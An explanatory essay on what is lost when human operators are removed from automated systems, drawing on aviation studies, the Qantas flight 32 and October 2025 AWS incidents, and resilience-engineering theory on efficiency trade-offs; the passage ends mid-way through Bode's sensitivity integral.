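# What is lost when human operators are removed from automated systems

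## What do "autonomous" and "adaptive capacity" mean?

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. In aircraft, power stations, hospitals, stock exchanges and data centres, engineers have given much of the routine control to machines, and the people who used to do it by hand now set targets, watch the process and step in when something goes wrong. Some designs remove those people altogether. Two research fields study the effects of these changes. Human factors, which dates from the early twentieth century, studies how people and machines work together. Resilience engineering, which began around 2006, studies how organisations keep working through events that nobody planned for. Both fields use ordinary words such as "autonomous" and "resilient" in special senses.

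### An airliner on autopilot

On an airliner in cruise, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold height and heading, the autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold speed, and the flight management computer supplies the route that the pilots entered. These tasks are part of flightpath management, which *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines as the planning, execution and assurance of the aircraft's trajectory and energy. When the autopilot is on, the automation does nearly all of the execution. The crew still does most of the planning and most of the assurance, which means checking that the aircraft is doing what it should.

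Two pilots share that work. In an alert reported in 50skyshades' *SAFO addresses pilot flying and pilot monitoring roles*, the FAA asks airlines to name one of them the pilot flying, who manages the flight path, and the other the pilot monitoring, who checks where the aircraft is and where it is heading. Monitoring takes effort, and JDA Solutions, a consultancy, advises pilots in its guide *FAA's AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface* to work out each climb, turn and level-off before it happens, so that they notice within seconds if the aircraft does something else. The monitoring pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying". According to ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, the FAA promoted the present title in 2003 because it made better sense to describe pilots by what they do.

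In this kind of work, which researchers call supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The person remains responsible even though the job has changed. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a set of recommendations to the aviation industry, recommends that airlines stress that pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds the monitor responsible for the result.

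The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied flights with a single pilot at the controls during cruise, and flights with a single pilot throughout. It required the cruise version to be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks of both. AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the project could not sufficiently demonstrate safety equal to that of present cockpits, which does not show that one pilot is unsafe. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations and an interested party, takes a harder line and lists the hazards as workload, fatigue, incapacitation, security, and unmanaged threats that lead to errors. None of these is a fault in the autopilot, which flies as well with one pilot as with two, so removing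 the second pilot mostly reduces the assurance that a flight will be safe.

If the crew moves to a ground station, the autopilot does the same work, but the crew members know only what the aircraft's sensors measure and the radio link carries, and their commands arrive with a delay. If there is no crew anywhere, the machine has to cope alone or fail. Some spacecraft have to operate this way because they are so far from Earth. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Remote Agent, NASA software for directing uncrewed craft on distant planetary missions, where signals take too long to travel to Earth and back for ground controllers to respond to an urgent problem in time.

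### Two meanings of autonomy

Most people would call Remote Agent autonomous, and some would say the same of an airliner on autopilot. The word covers two properties, which Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage alone, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. Self-sufficiency depends on the engineering and the situation. Self-directedness depends on what people permit, since only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine and only people answer for the outcome.

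People under-rely on a machine when they let it do less than it can. The early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, because a failure would have cost so much that a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. The opposite error is over-trust, where people let a machine do more than it is capable of and it goes on acting in a situation it cannot handle. Removing the crew from a cockpit makes the aircraft more self-directed but no more self-sufficient. Any gain in self-sufficiency has to come from separate engineering, and AINonline reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it will recommend single-pilot flights on large airliners.

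Even a machine with both properties in balance can be hard to work with. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a central figure in resilience engineering, uses the term "strong silent automation" for a capable machine that gives its operators too few signs of what it is doing or will do. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Observability is how easily people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability is how easily they can change it. When observability is poor, operators encounter automation surprises, in which the automation does something they did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

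*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each part can have a different level of automation, so the machine is not ranked on one scale from manual to fully autonomous. The degree of automation is then how much of the whole task the machine does. Even this measure needs care, because a mission consists of many changing functions, often running at once, each with its own division between human and computer. On an airliner, for example, the autopilot may be holding altitude while the computer predicts the fuel at arrival and the pilots decide whether to go round a storm. A 2012 report of the US Defense Science Board, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, advised the Pentagon for this reason to stop debating definitions of levels of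 autonomy.

### Inside and outside the envelope

Self-sufficiency is relative to a range of situations. The competence envelope is the range that a system, or a machine within it, can handle as designed. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a home thermostat, which works well in a house but would not be adequate as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A thermostat can also fail at home. If its sensor drifts out of calibration and reads too low, it will keep heating a room that is already warm. Such automation is literal-minded, meaning that it acts correctly on its model of the world but cannot detect that the model is wrong.

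Systems differ in how they behave at the edge of what they can handle. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past that edge. The edge may be sharp or blurred, and it may move. Woods holds that a system's stakeholders tend to think it is less brittle than it is.

Robustness is the ability to absorb a disturbance and carry on. Engineers build it into systems to handle disturbances they can foresee. For instance, a web service runs on several servers, and if one of them dies, software sends its traffic to the others and customers notice nothing. But the service may also fail in a way that nobody foresaw. The operators then have to improvise, as *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes, by working out what to do on the fly and changing the running system. If they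 do this well, the service recovers.

The two cases differ in whether the event fits the model behind the design, not in how rare it is. An engine failure on a twin-engined airliner is rare, but manufacturers design for it and crews rehearse it, so it lies inside the envelope. Woods calls an event that does not fit the model a model surprise, however probable it was. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) borrows a description from a 2000 paper by Carlson and Doyle: complex systems can be robust to the disturbances their designers had in mind "yet fragile to unexpected perturbations and design flaws". Woods also argues that pursuing efficiency makes this pattern more pronounced.

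Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch its performance beyond its normal limits when something unexpected happens. His example is a hospital emergency department after a mass casualty event. The department brings in new resources and changes its priorities and working relationships, rather than just doing its usual work faster.

Stretching uses up a system's reserves. A system is saturated when current demands have used up its means of responding. Woods (2019) gives an example from urban firefighting. A commander who waits until the need is certain before asking for more crews has asked too late, so commanders keep a tactical reserve and try to avoid "all hands" situations, in which every crew is busy. Two commanders may be fighting identical fires equally well, but the one with a crew in reserve can also respond to the next surprise.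 Woods proposes measuring this difference as the risk of saturation, which compares a system's remaining capacity with what present and coming demands will take.

He describes three ways in which the ability to stretch breaks down:

- Decompensation: trouble grows and spreads faster than people can organise a response.
- Working at cross-purposes: each group succeeds locally and makes things worse for another, as when fire crews turn their hoses against each other from opposite sides.
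- Getting stuck in outdated approaches: people keep to a strategy that used to work after the evidence has turned against it.

Adaptive capacity is a system's potential to change how it works when events fall outside what its designers or planners provided for. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods argues that this potential exists before it is needed. His example of success is space shuttle mission control, whose staff built up their skill at handling anomalies while expecting that the next one would not match anything they had planned or practised for. Often the right course is to follow the plan, and adaptive capacity is then the ability to keep judging whether the plan still fits.

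That definition does not mention people. Woods separately claims that catching the breakdowns of plans and designs is "a fundamentally human capability". Bradshaw and colleagues likewise expected machines to remain limited in the generality of their reasoning and adaptation "for the foreseeable future", but they wrote in 2013, and the machines of that time are a poor guide to present ones. The definition does not settle whether a machine could supply adaptive capacity, which is a question for evidence.

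Other writers use these words differently. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, compiled 91 definitions of resilience-related terms for critical infrastructure. They found that some authors use "adaptive capacity" to mean the ability to learn lessons after a disruption, while others use it to mean the ability to keep functioning during one. They also doubt that resilience has a true opposite. Woods (2015) had already sorted the uses of "resilience" into four groups, including rebound after trauma, robustness, and graceful extensibility. Moerman (2022) notes that the basic rules of Woods's own theory need further testing and makes a first attempt with a single historical case, the introduction of new trains on a railway. Woods's terms are useful for sorting cases even if some of those rules turn out to be wrong.

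### The substitution myth

Plans to remove operators often rest on the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Critics call this the substitution myth. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the thinking behind it to a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which gave rise to lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Designers can use such lists to assign each task to whichever does it better. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object that counting who does what cannot capture the effects of automation, because automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

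Experience in the cockpit partly supports them. When the autopilot took over the steering, pilots gained new work, such as programming the computer, predicting its behaviour and cross-checking the result, and the industry eventually found it needed a new job title. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point with a household robot, whose owner stops doing the chore and starts setting goals for the robot and monitoring its progress. They also observe that operators need different knowledge and have more threads to track, although designers promise that automation will reduce the knowledge they need and free up their attention. By their account, the US Navy's "Human Systems Integration" programme began from the belief that more capable machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. They call this short-sighted because coordinating with others is itself a large part of the work.

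Parasuraman and colleagues agree with Dekker and Woods that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, but they think a careful framework can still give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Dekker and Woods would stop treating the division of tasks as the main question and ask how people and machines can get along together. The critics do not claim that every job needs a person. Bradshaw and colleagues, for example, accept that there is a good argument for minimising human involvement in some industrial manufacturing.

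Automation also changes operators. People who have been watching a process instead of controlling it take over more slowly and less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Over a longer period, they may also lose skills they no longer use, which is called deskilling. Bainbridge (1983) argued that for such reasons automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. A company might conclude that operators weakened in these ways are not worth keeping.

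A list of an operator's tasks covers only the work that somebody has foreseen, and adaptive capacity concerns the rest. A pilot who notices that the aircraft is about to turn the wrong way, or a web engineer who repairs a fault of an unknown kind, may be doing something the designers never wrote down as a task. A company that builds machines for all the operator's listed tasks may therefore still lose something when it removes the operator, though the substitution view implies that it would not.

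## What do operators contribute that a system's design does not show?

Only about one airline flight in ten goes exactly as the crew planned it and entered it into the flight management computer. On the rest, the crew has to change the plan because of a storm, a technical fault or a new instruction from air traffic control. The figure comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers wrote for the FAA.

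Many of these changes, such as accepting a new altitude, are routine work rather than improvisation. But the group also found that aviation relies on pilots to make up for gaps in the equipment. For example, some holding patterns stored in navigation databases are wrong, so pilots have to check the one they select, and the correct version may be on a different chart from the one they are using. Regulators sometimes approve less precise equipment on the assumption that pilots will compensate for it. Adaptive capacity matters most when, unlike in these cases, nobody knows about the gap in advance.

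### Five kinds of adaptive work

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) examines what pilots and air traffic controllers do when events depart from the plan. The NASA-led team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights, asking each to describe something unplanned or unexpected that had happened in routine work. The team also interviewed 12 controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. The answers, together with accident investigations, illustrate five kinds of adaptive work.

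Operators notice weak signs of trouble. Pilots and controllers told the researchers that they watch for changes in the feel of the controls or the pace of operations, and listen for stress or inexperience in a voice on the radio. They also share what they notice. Pilots who had hit a bird reported it on the shared frequency, which warned the controller and the aircraft behind them but did not help their own flight.

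Operators notice problems more easily when they already know what should happen next. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group analysed observers' notes from normal flights and found that the crews who avoided confusion about the autopilot's mode had worked out beforehand what each selection would make the aircraft do. They had also briefed each other more thoroughly than the procedures required. Making the required callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from this confusion.

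Operators sometimes have to reinterpret a situation because the signs are clear but their obvious interpretation is wrong. In 2005, a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth allowed readings from an accelerometer known to be faulty to reach the autopilot and the main flight computer. The aircraft's documents gave the crew no specific guidance on assessing the upset that followed. The working group lists this flight among the rare cases in which pilots had to rely on their own knowledge, skill and experience.

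Operators improvise when no procedure fits. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow, a situation that British investigators called unprecedented. The crew kept the aircraft under control, so it hit the ground with its wings level. Smaller improvisations are routine. Nine of the 12 controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that they made traffic decisions not covered by any policy or procedure at least once a week.

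However, departing from a procedure is not always good judgement. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, only 12.4% of which kept fully to the height and track of the published arrival route. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, but flight tracks alone do not show why they deviated.

People also drop lesser goals to protect more important ones. The pilots described a hierarchy of goals with safety at the base, in which they give up efficiency, comfort and helping others first. The captain of US Airways flight 1549 faced an extreme version of this choice in 2009, when birds disabled both engines after take-off from New York. He gave up on reaching an airport and landed on the Hudson River, which US investigators concluded gave the best chance of survival. The aircraft's automated protection against pitching up too far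 also helped.

The fifth kind of work is calling in help. Pilots described asking others for information, dividing tasks with a colleague and handing some to the automation. Holbrook and colleagues focused on individuals, so their interviews provide less evidence of how teams and organisations do this.

### How often crews step in

The best figures on normal flights come from Line Operational Safety Audits, in which trained observers who know the job watch crews work and record the threats and errors they deal with. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights. Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed and a factor in 15% of the accidents.

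The group treats those major incidents as cases in which pilots successfully managed the malfunction. Its figures are consistent with either crews or backup systems usually stopping malfunctions from becoming accidents, and most types of failure have a backup or a procedure. The figures include no comparison with flights that had the same faults and no crew.

The 20% can include minor faults as well as serious ones, because the group defines a threat as something that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce safety margins. Holbrook and colleagues restate the figure as the share of flights with malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which goes a little further than the group's own wording. The figure for bad weather needs the same caution, because observers recorded it as a threat on almost 60% of flights without grading how bad it was.

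The controllers in the NASA study gave much higher estimates for their own work. Ten of the 12 said they showed resilient performance at least once per session, and a controller works several sessions a day. However, the researchers had just given them a presentation on resilience engineering, and the controllers were judging themselves. Their answers are good evidence that experienced controllers recognise this kind of work, but they don't reliably show how often controllers do it.

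Holbrook and colleagues also looked for evidence of it in flight recorder data. They took 500 flights that had been too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach and 500 that had not, and trained a machine-learning model to recognise the earlier conditions that tended to lead to excess speed. They then searched the second group for flights that had entered such a condition and left it. On one of these, the selected speed was unusually high for that stage of the descent. When the selected speed dropped, the model's estimate of the risk fell sharply.

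A second test used 980 departures from Barcelona to find where crews checked the rudder, ailerons and elevators before take-off. The procedure lets pilots choose when to do this check, and nearly half did it at the same turn onto the taxiway beside the runway. There they can probably see the queue for take-off and have little navigation left to do.

These tests suggest that pilots manage their margins and workload in ways that nobody wrote down. The tests do not establish how many accidents this prevents. Recordings do not show the pilots' reasons, so the researchers want to combine them with interviews and observation.

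### Qantas flight 32

Individual cases show more of how operators reason. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), Qantas flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines broke loose and burst.

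Fragments tore through the left wing and into the underside of the aircraft, damaging about 650 wires, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. One bundle ran along the front of the wing, and another, under the fuselage, carried the backup for some of the same systems. Damage to both disabled those systems. Regulators give manufacturers a model of the harm to expect from a burst engine. The damage to this aircraft exceeded that model, so it was a model surprise in Woods's sense.

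The pilots heard two bangs. The captain immediately set the autopilot to hold altitude and heading, and expected the autothrust to reduce power as the aircraft levelled off. The autothrust was no longer active, so he pulled the thrust levers back himself. Meanwhile, the aircraft's monitoring display showed a turbine overheat warning, followed by what the ATSB calls a multitude of other messages. The crew assessed the situation, completed their first actions and got clearance to circle east of the airport while they worked through the procedures. Before landing, they checked how well they could control the damaged aircraft.

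They landed safely, but fuel was leaking from the left wing, and the outer engine on that side kept running after the normal shutdown procedure. Emergency services spread water and foam under the wing, and the passengers left by stairs on the other side. The flight crew, maintenance engineers and emergency services tried several ways to stop the engine. About three hours after landing, they succeeded by pumping foam straight into its inlet.

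The ATSB found that the crew managed the event as a competent team, following standard procedures and practices. The PARC/CAST group instead cites the flight as an example of pilots relying on their own knowledge when checklists were missing or when several failures called for several checklists at once. Both descriptions can be right, because the crew had procedures for many of the individual failures but had to judge for themselves what the failures meant together.

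The crew also had more help than usual because a check and training exercise had put five pilots on board, and the additional pilots assisted while the aircraft was circling. Nobody can tell from one flight how a crew of two would have coped, but the extra pilots gave this crew a reserve that the aircraft's design did not require.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

In the Qantas case, a mechanical failure overwhelmed the aircraft's systems. In October 2025, a fault in the automation itself caused an outage of more than 14 hours at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies. AWS gives its own account of the outage in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*.

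The trouble began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and relies on automation to update them. A program called the Planner draws up lists of addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. Just before midnight, Pacific time, on 19 October, this sequence occurred:

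1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that had just come into force.

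The directory now held no address for DynamoDB in that region. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the spare copies did not help.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes. By 1:15 am they had applied temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. By 2:25 am they had restored all the DNS information.

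The engineers then faced a problem that had no established recovery procedure. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses a manager program that must hold a current lease on each physical machine before it can start new servers there. Many leases had expired during the outage, and there were so many to renew that the manager's attempts timed out. Each failure added more work to the queue. After trying several remedies, the engineers restricted incoming requests at 4:14 am and began restarting selected manager machines, which cleared the queues. The manager had recovered all its leases by 5:28 am.

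Later that morning, a safeguard made matters worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, use automatic health checks to remove faulty machines. New servers were entering service before their network connections were ready, so working servers repeatedly failed and passed the checks, and the automation removed them. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic failover, which ended the connection errors. They could correct the automation because they could see that the checks were wrong. In another service, they delayed less urgent work so that more urgent requests could go through.

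AWS still has reason to automate the management of its directory. People would struggle to match the volume of routine changes that the automation handles, and the engineers needed hours to repair damage the programs had done in moments. The account is also the company's own and mentions the failed remedies only in passing. But it describes two points at which the automation could not recover by itself, and one at which people had to stop it.

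Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Some of what the engineers learned that night will become part of the design, but the next unexpected failure will probably be different.

Both recoveries drew in people beyond those who normally ran the system. In *Building and Revising Adaptive Capacity Sharing for Technical Incident Response*, Cook and Long (2021) report a field study of how a technical organisation finds and keeps such people for its incidents. They found that sharing them across units lets the organisation expand its response when an event is unexpectedly severe, which is a form of graceful extensibility. They also propose that deliberately adjusting these arrangements is a hallmark of resilience engineering in practice. A study of one organisation can explain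 how the sharing works but cannot establish how much time it would save elsewhere.

### The "human error" figure

The usual objection is that people cause most accidents. Writers on aviation often put the share at 70 to 80%, and Holbrook and colleagues cite a figure of up to 80%. Some companies see such figures as a reason to automate. In its plans for urban air transport, Uber identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

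The figure covers accidents in which human error played a part, not only those it caused alone. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found a manual handling error in more than 60% of the accident reports it reviewed. Those errors tended to occur alongside other problems, including inadequate training, difficulty taking over from the automation, and automation whose behaviour was not apparent to the pilots. An analyst could classify the same accident under pilot error, training or design.

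The count also depends on whose errors the analyst includes. An engine on Qantas flight 32 failed because a factory had made an oil pipe with too thin a wall, and the ATSB found that some manufacturing staff had not followed procedures. The flaw behind the AWS outage was in software that people had presumably written. Removing the pilots or the engineers on duty would not have prevented either error.

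A more basic problem with the "human error" figure is that it leaves out the accidents that operators prevented. Suppose that over some period H accidents involve operator error, M do not, and operators prevent S others. The "human error" share is H / (H + M). Without operators, and with nothing in their place, there would have been M + S accidents instead of M + H. The operators therefore made the system safer only if S is larger than H, and the share does not include S.

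If eight out of ten accidents involve operator error, the share is 80%. If the operators prevented three other accidents, removing them would cut the total from ten to five. If they prevented a hundred, removing them would raise it to 102. This calculation is crude, because some of the eight accidents might have happened anyway, and a replacement machine would prevent some accidents and cause others. Still, the 80% share alone does not show whether removing the operators would reduce or increase accidents.

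Nobody knows S, partly because few people record it. Holbrook and colleagues cite a probability of about one in five million for a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight, and investigators study the accidents far more closely than the other flights. NASA's safety reporting system has 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for its main cause, but only four for what a controller did about it. Controllers also told the researchers that they seldom thought of reporting a successful adaptation, because dealing with disturbances was their job.

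Standard engineering measures have a similar gap. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, point out that reliability is the probability that a system will not fail within a given time, so it generally leaves out how well the system recovers from a failure. Engineers calculate total risk by multiplying the probability of each accident scenario by its consequences and adding up the results. This total omits any scenario that nobody has listed, along with a crew's ability to handle it.

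The missing recoveries do not prove that S is larger than H. Qantas flight 32 and the Hudson landing are famous because they ended well, and other crews have failed to recover aircraft that could still fly. A good outcome can also follow a poor decision. In the audits that the PARC/CAST group used, crews continued to a landing on 97% of unstabilised approaches, meaning those in which the aircraft's speed, path or configuration was outside the normal limits. Nearly all of those landings were within limits, but that does not mean every decision to continue was wise. As Holbrook and colleagues warn, people can take risks and still complete the flight safely.

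The balance between S and H will also vary from one system to another. Operators are more likely to be protective where surprises are common and there is time to respond, as there was over Singapore. They may cause more accidents than they prevent where the work is repetitive, surprises are rare and a moment's inattention can kill. To find out, researchers must compare similar operations with and without operators, as they have begun to do for driverless cars.

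## Why does efficiency tend to cost resilience, and why is the cost hidden?

A busy airport may schedule almost as many landings as its runways can handle. In good weather this gets the most use out of them. But if fog closes a runway for half an hour, the delayed flights have no free slots to move into, and the delays may last into the evening. *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, a text on safety at work, uses such an airport as an example of a system with little room for disruption. An airport that left a quarter of its slots empty would recover sooner, but on most days the empty slots would look like waste.

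Operators can look like waste in the same way. They cost money every day, and on most days they use only some of their skills. A company that removes them becomes more efficient, in that it gets the same output from fewer resources under the conditions it expects. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi (2021) argues in *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience* that efficiency requires the best fit to an existing environment. Graceful extensibility matters when the environment changes, and a system can lose much of it before anyone has reason to notice.

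### Five trade-offs

Hoffman and Woods (2011), in *Beyond Simon's Slice*, describe five trade-offs that limit what people and machines can achieve when they work together:

- Optimality and resilience: a system that fits its present conditions very closely has less room to change when they do. A hospital that staffs its wards for the average number of patients has nobody to spare in an epidemic.
- Efficiency and thoroughness: people cannot check everything before they act. A pilot can accept a holding pattern from the navigation database at once, or spend time comparing it with the chart.
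- Revelation and reflection: any one point of view reveals some things and hides others, and comparing several takes time. An engineer watching the load on a server may not know that customers cannot log in until someone from the help desk calls.
- Acute and chronic goals: urgent goals compete with lasting ones. An airline that cancels a training day to cover a shortage of pilots benefits that week, while any harm to safety may take years to appear.
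- Concentrated and distributed action: a commander who directs every fire crew can stop them from working against each other, but crews who decide for themselves can react faster to what they find inside the building.

Removing operators meets an immediate goal by saving wages. It also takes away a point of view from which someone might have noticed trouble, and it concentrates action in the software.

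In *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs*, Woods (2013) claims that five trade-offs limit every human adaptive system, and presents them as a "potential unification" of research on physical systems with research on high-risk work. He also notes that complexity theorists were still looking for a formal way to derive the many trade-offs they observe from a few basic ones. His list of fundamental trade-offs is therefore a proposal, and nobody has proved that there are exactly five.

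### Optimality against resilience

Efficiency can reduce resilience by removing spare capacity or by building assumptions into a design. The software blog Made of Bugs describes both, and explains that redundancy requires idle capacity. Suppose a web service needs 100 servers and runs at three sites. To survive the loss of any one site, it needs 50 servers at each, so a third of its 150 servers are normally idle. To survive the loss of any two, it needs 100 at each, and two thirds are idle.

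The blog's example of a built-in assumption is Sorbet, a tool that checks programs for errors. Its designers had it work out the type of each piece of data in a single pass, looking only at nearby code. This made Sorbet much more efficient, but it also made many features of competing tools impossible or prohibitively hard to add, because so much of Sorbet's code depended on that decision.

Brosi, Hall and colleagues, in *Trade-offs among resilience, robustness, and performance and how we might study them*, make a similar distinction for biological systems between trade-offs that come from limited resources and those that come from a network's structure. The difference affects how easily a decision can be reversed. A company can buy more servers within weeks, but Sorbet's designers would have to rebuild much of the tool. Removing operators can start as a way to save resources and later become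 part of the design. If engineers leave out the displays and manual controls because nobody will use them, the company cannot restore the old arrangement just by hiring people.

Computer control can also make a network depend on more things. According to *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016), a sophisticated computer network will make a power grid perform better, but may also make cascading failures larger and slower to repair. The computers need electricity and the grid needs the computers, so a failure in either can spread to the other. The paper also cites a finding that a cautious, deliberately sub-optimal design is generally more likely to avoid disaster than the optimal one.

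Inefficiency alone does not make a system resilient. An airport can leave slots empty and still have no plan for fog, and a company can employ operators who have neither the training nor the authority to do anything unusual. Spare capacity helps only if people or machines can put it to a new use when necessary.

### Efficiency and thoroughness at work

Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist and a founder of resilience engineering, described the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off in a 2009 book. People have limited time, so the more of it they spend checking and preparing, the less they have for getting the work done. They check less when demand for output rises, and check more and produce less when safety becomes the main concern.

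A mechanic who has inspected the same valve 200 times and always found it sound may give it a glance and move on to a part that often fails. This is usually a sensible use of her time, and her employer benefits from it every day. If the valve is cracked on the 201st inspection, investigators may call the same glance negligent. Hollnagel argues that the habit behind the failure is also behind most of the successes. Resilience engineers therefore want to study ordinary work as well as accidents. University of St Andrews' *Resilience Engineering* illustrates the reason with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which means that 9,999 events out of 10,000 went well.

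Automation can carry out the listed checks every time without getting bored or falling behind, which makes the checking more thorough. But its designers also have limited time and face pressure to finish, so they have to decide how many situations to analyse and test before release. Part of the trade-off between thoroughness and time therefore moves from the operator to the designer. The designer has to make the choice earlier and with less information about the situation in which it will matter, whereas an operator who is short of time can at least see the current conditions.

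### The law of stretched systems

In *Outmaneuvering Complexity*, Woods argues that any slack new technology creates does not last. His law of stretched systems states that "every system is continuously stretched to operate at its new capacity." People use an improvement to pursue their goals further, which pushes the system back towards its limits and makes the work faster and more complicated.

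Suppose controllers at an airport can safely handle 40 landings an hour and the airport schedules 36. A new spacing tool raises the safe number to 50. If the schedule stayed at 36, the margin would grow from four landings an hour to 14. But airlines want the slots and the airport wants the fees, so within a few years the airport schedules 48, which leaves a margin of two. More flights now depend on the tool than ever used the old system, and if it fails, controllers must cancel at least eight landings an hour to go back to the old way of working. Nobody has acted foolishly, and passengers have gained from the extra flights.

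The same thing can happen to staff. If a machine halves an operator's routine work, the company can let the operator use the free time to look ahead, or it can assign the operator twice as many machines. With the second choice, several problems on the same day may overwhelm the operator.

In *Autonomy and Resilience*, Woods describes a longer cycle, with high-frequency trading as one example. People looking for an advantage adopt new sensors and connections, which let them work at a scale or speed that only automation can handle. Gaps and surprises then appear, and people adapt to cover them. This growth makes automation hard to give up and creates new work for the people that automation was supposed to replace.

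"Law" is a strong word for a common result of competition and ambition that people can resist. Fire commanders keep crews in reserve, and aviation regulators require airliners to carry extra fuel. The law is more plausible as a prediction about systems where nobody is responsible for protecting the margin. Researchers could test it by recording how much of its capacity a system uses before an upgrade and for several years afterwards.

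### Robust yet fragile

Woods's law concerns what people do with an improvement. He also borrows a description of design, often shortened to "robust yet fragile", from the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle. They argued that optimisation for the expected disturbances produces both the robustness and the fragility.

They illustrated the idea with a model forest, in which sparks start fires and firebreaks stop them from spreading. In a much simpler version, a forest of 100 hectares has room for one firebreak, and any spark burns the whole plot in which it lands. In the past, 90% of sparks have landed on the ten westernmost hectares, so the best place for the firebreak is along the edge of those ten. Nine sparks in ten will then burn 10 hectares and the tenth will burn 90, for an average loss of 18 hectares. With a firebreak down the middle, every spark would burn 50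 hectares.

Suppose the weather changes and 90% of sparks fall to the east. The average loss rises to 82 hectares with the carefully placed firebreak, but stays at 50 with the firebreak in the middle. The planner's choice was correct given the records, but it made the forest fragile because it put all the protection where the records showed it would do the most good.

The argument applies most directly to designs whose protection is fixed in advance. A fire crew that can cut a new firebreak during a fire changes the result, because it can put some of the protection where the fire is. Woods argues in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that operators often adapt systems in this way, and that brittle systems fail less often than their design would suggest because people make up for the shortfalls.

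### Bode's integral

Control engineering has an exact result of a similar kind, published in 1945 by Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. It concerns feedback loops, in which a controller measures a process, compares the measurement with a target and corrects the difference. Cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's engine to hold its speed.

The sensitivity function, S, describes how well the loop handles disturbances. For a disturbance that rises and falls at a given frequency, |S| is its effect with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. If |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the effect. If |S| is 1, feedback makes no difference, and if |S| is 2, feedback doubles the effect.

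Bode's result applies when the loop is stable in operation and two further conditions hold. The open loop, meaning the controller and process with the feedback connection cut, must also be stable. And its transfer function, the formula that relates output to input at each frequency, must have at least two more poles than zeros. Poles are the values at which the formula becomes infinite, and zeros are the values at which it becomes zero. In practical terms, the condition means that the response dies away quickly as disturbances get faster, as it does in most physical equipment. Then, over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity,

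∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

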